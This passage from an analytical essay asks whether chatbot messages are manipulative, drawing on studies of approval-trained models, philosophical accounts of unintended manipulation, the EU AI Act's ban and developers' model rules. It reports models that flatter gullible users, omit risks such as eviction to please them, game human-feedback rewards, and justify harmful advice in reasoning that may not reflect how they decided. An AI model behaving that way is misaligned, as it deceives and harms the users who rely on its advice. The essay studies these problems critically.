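The remedy is to compare replies to prompts like the reader's own. A tester could also change one detail, as Williams and colleagues did, by sending the loan question once from a user who sounds confident and once from one who sounds easily led. If the warning about eviction regularly disappears in the second case, the user's apparent gullibility is affecting the advice. An outsider could run this test on a commercial chatbot without access to the reference model. The test doesn't show where the pattern came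 from, since a model could also have learned it from con artists' letters in its pretraining data.

Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as for the user's own good. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply. Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it out.

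Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to learn why it took particular actions. Applied to the loan advice, their methods might show that signs of gullibility in the question helped produce a flattering sentence. That would be evidence about this one message, which a rate can't provide. To find out whether approval training was responsible, the researchers would still have to look for the same mechanism in the reference model.

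## Whether to judge the model or the message

People who disagree about what makes a message manipulative may be judging different things. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot should stay on sale needs to know whether its messages generally manipulate readers, while the person who asked about the loan wants to know whether the one paragraph they received is manipulative.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a week and puts unfair pressure on the reader in one answer in 200. That makes 5,000 bad answers a week, which is a good reason to fix the chatbot. But anyone who called all its answers manipulative would be wrong about 99.5% of them. An auditor would also learn very little about the chatbot from one harmless answer, since they would have to read about 600 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

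### What a concept of manipulation is for

After describing Daniel and the stranger who looks like his ex-partner, Pepp and colleagues offer two ways forward in their Cardiff University essay. We could revise the intention-free account so that it no longer counts such cases as manipulation, or we could admit that we don't really know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They choose to revise the account because they think we need a concept of manipulation to help us find sources of influence whose manipulative features are "sustained by their effectiveness", so that we can stop them from repeatedly influencing people in the same way. On this view, we can ignore one-off accidents like Daniel's encounter with the stranger.

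Wiping away an ordinary streak of mud solves Jane's problem, but if the pavement machine made the streak, it will spray another, most likely of whichever kind has worked best. If Jane knows the streak came from the machine, she knows to deal with the machine, even if nobody meant any harm.

A model's training history is evidence about what the model will do. If a company rewarded a chatbot for users' approval, testers have reason to look for flattery, especially in replies to people who seem likely to reward it. Other evidence can outweigh the history. If thorough tests find no flattery, we needn't condemn the model for its training, let alone a harmless paragraph it wrote. This also resolves Søgaard's case of a model that feedback training leaves unchanged. If we know the model behaves exactly as it did before, the extra training is no further evidence about its future messages.

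However, a model can repeat a form of influence for reasons other than its effectiveness. Suppose a model learned guilt trips from novels in its pretraining data, and no developer ever rewarded them. It might still send them to thousands of readers, who would have as much reason to want them stopped as if raters had encouraged them. Pepp and colleagues could reply that people write guilt trips because they work, but that cause is far removed from the model. A better reply is that the two cases need different remedies. Training the model out of a habit it learned from novels may solve the problem for good, whereas a habit that users reward could return with the next update.

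The word "sustained" also fits some chatbots better than others. If a company keeps retraining a model on users' ratings, its flattery can last for as long as users reward it. A downloaded model that nobody retrains will go on flattering people even if the flattery no longer works on any of them. If we want to stop repeated influence, we still have reason to care about a model after its training ends.

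### A complaint about one message

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that an operation carries no serious risks, and she agrees to have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines valid consent, though they agree much less about which kinds of influence are manipulative. To decide whether this patient's consent was valid, we need to know how the message affected her decision. Good advice to 199 other patients doesn't help her, and a bad record with other patients wouldn't invalidate her consent if the message she received had been fair and accurate.

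Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and counts someone's behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. The patient could then ask whether an injustice explains why she agreed to the operation, without first settling whether the chatbot behaved manipulatively. This question is still about causes, but it concerns what led to her decision rather than what led to the message.

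A defender of Pepp and colleagues can say that most of the patient's complaint can be made without the word "manipulation". The message was false, it concerned her health and she relied on it. These facts are enough to show that her consent was uninformed, and they would be true even if the model had produced the message by chance. Calling the message manipulative would add a warning that the same thing may happen to other patients.

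This answer works well when a message is false. It is less convincing for a guilt trip, which may contain no false statements. The reader's complaint is that the message made it hard to think clearly about the decision, and people ordinarily call that manipulative. A guilt trip produced by a fluke would have put the same pressure on the reader, so it would be strange to deny that the message was manipulative because the model was unlikely to do it again.

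### Sorting messages by how they persuade

A reader can judge a message without considering how it was produced. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to make people's decision-making worse or less their own.

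The researchers quote a definition of manipulation that requires intention, but their own definition of a manipulative output doesn't mention intention, training or selection. Under their definition, either all three copies of the loan advice are manipulative or none of them is.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Someone might use good arguments to persuade you to give a child a nutritious meal, when neither of you knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The meal harms the child, although there was nothing wrong with the persuasion. On many accounts, manipulation does some harm through the process itself, even if the person makes a good choice.

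They admit the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might give a client scientific evidence for exercising more and also shame them about their body.

Although their definition applies to single outputs, they give two reasons to consider the whole system. Chatbots have too many conversations for people to review, and a long conversation can persuade someone in steps too small to notice. The remedies they list include RLHF itself. For instance, a developer could ask raters to mark down manipulative replies and train the model on those ratings. On the inheritance view, the model's replies would presumably still be tainted, even though this training had made manipulation less common.

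### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
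4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. But distorting behaviour isn't enough without one of the listed techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, say that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban.

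The loan paragraph almost certainly does too, since nothing suggests it would cause significant harm. The drafts that leave out the risk of eviction are a harder case. They could harm the brother, and the ban covers harm to people other than the reader. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each option. It also cites a consumer case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. A regulator could therefore object to a message even if every sentence was true, but would still have to show that leaving out the eviction risk was a manipulative or deceptive technique.

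### Manipulation that nobody intended

The Commission says in its guidelines, which do not bind courts, that the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the phrase seems to require somebody with a purpose. The objective can belong to the system itself, because the Act allows for AI systems with implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies when nobody intends manipulation.

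The Commission's guidelines also describe two ways in which training might teach a system manipulative techniques, regardless of what its provider intends. The training data may contain many examples of them (the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this point). Or, in the Commission's words, "reinforcement learning from human feedback can be 'gamed' through manipulative techniques". Similarly, the Commission says a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance on a task.

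This supports part of the case for looking at training, but not the inheritance view. The Commission mentions human feedback to explain how a system could come to manipulate people by accident. It doesn't suggest that human feedback makes every output manipulative, and the ban still applies only if the system uses a manipulative technique. The ban concerns what a system does, so it seems not to matter whether the technique came from training or from picking the most persuasive draft. A developer couldn't avoid the ban by distilling the search into a model and giving the model away, because the ban covers open-source systems too.

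Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is excepted, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. One way to apply this exception, based on Pepp and colleagues' argument, would be to count a guilt trip that the model hardly ever writes as incidental, but not a habit that users' ratings had strengthened. A regulator would then need to know about the model's training, or at least how often the behaviour occurs, before deciding about a single message.

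The Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation. These duties apply to the system as a whole, but anyone affected can complain to the authorities, so a single bad conversation can lead to an investigation.

When a system affects a group, the authorities normally ask how it would affect an average member. That test could miss a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which gave bad advice only to the few users who rewarded it. The Commission says authorities may look at specific individuals instead, for example when the manipulation is highly personalised.

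A company may still reward a model in its laboratory for being as manipulative as possible, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The Commission says developers may experiment at that stage with techniques that could be illegal in a consumer product. The exemption doesn't cover tests on people in real-world conditions.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the law is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A therapy chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, and the Commission makes the same point about psychological harm. But an investigator who reads the messages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. The effect of engagement ranking on the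 Chai app built up in a similar way. Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI helps much, because some evidence suggests that such labels make people trust it more.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers' own rules about influence apply to far more messages than the EU's ban because they don't require significant harm. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

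Most of this concerns what a message may do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to consequences they have overlooked. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision.

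Under these rules, a reply about the brother should mention the eviction risk if the reader seems to have overlooked it. Leaving it out to please the reader would make the reply bad, whether the habit came from pretraining, users' ratings or a search among drafts.

The Spec also affects training, because OpenAI says it trains its models to respect the Spec's boundaries. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that the document contains some public commitments about the intent behind training and how the company deploys its models. But a rule about how a model should behave doesn't by itself determine which signals a developer may reward. The thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update shows how a reward can work against the behaviour a company wants. As Constantin notes, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and is testing new ways to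 teach them its values.

Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's Spec, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action. A description of character applies first to the model, since character shows in behaviour across many situations. It gives training a target, and it also provides a standard for single messages, because a guilt trip can be at odds with good character even if no rule mentions guilt trips. But like a rule about behaviour, it leaves open which ratings to reward, and it doesn't guarantee that the character will show in every message. Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often work only in narrow contexts, which is a reason to check the messages as well.

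Rules for a model can also miss a choice made by someone else's software. Even if a well-behaved model writes sixteen honest drafts about the loan, an operator's judging program could pick one that leaves out the eviction risk. The model doesn't control that choice, so a rule against it has to apply to the operator. OpenAI has such a rule. In an earlier version of the Spec, reposted on CSDN, OpenAI said it would not let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the October update left these red lines unchanged. The EU's ban also applies to operators, but only if the search leads to significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
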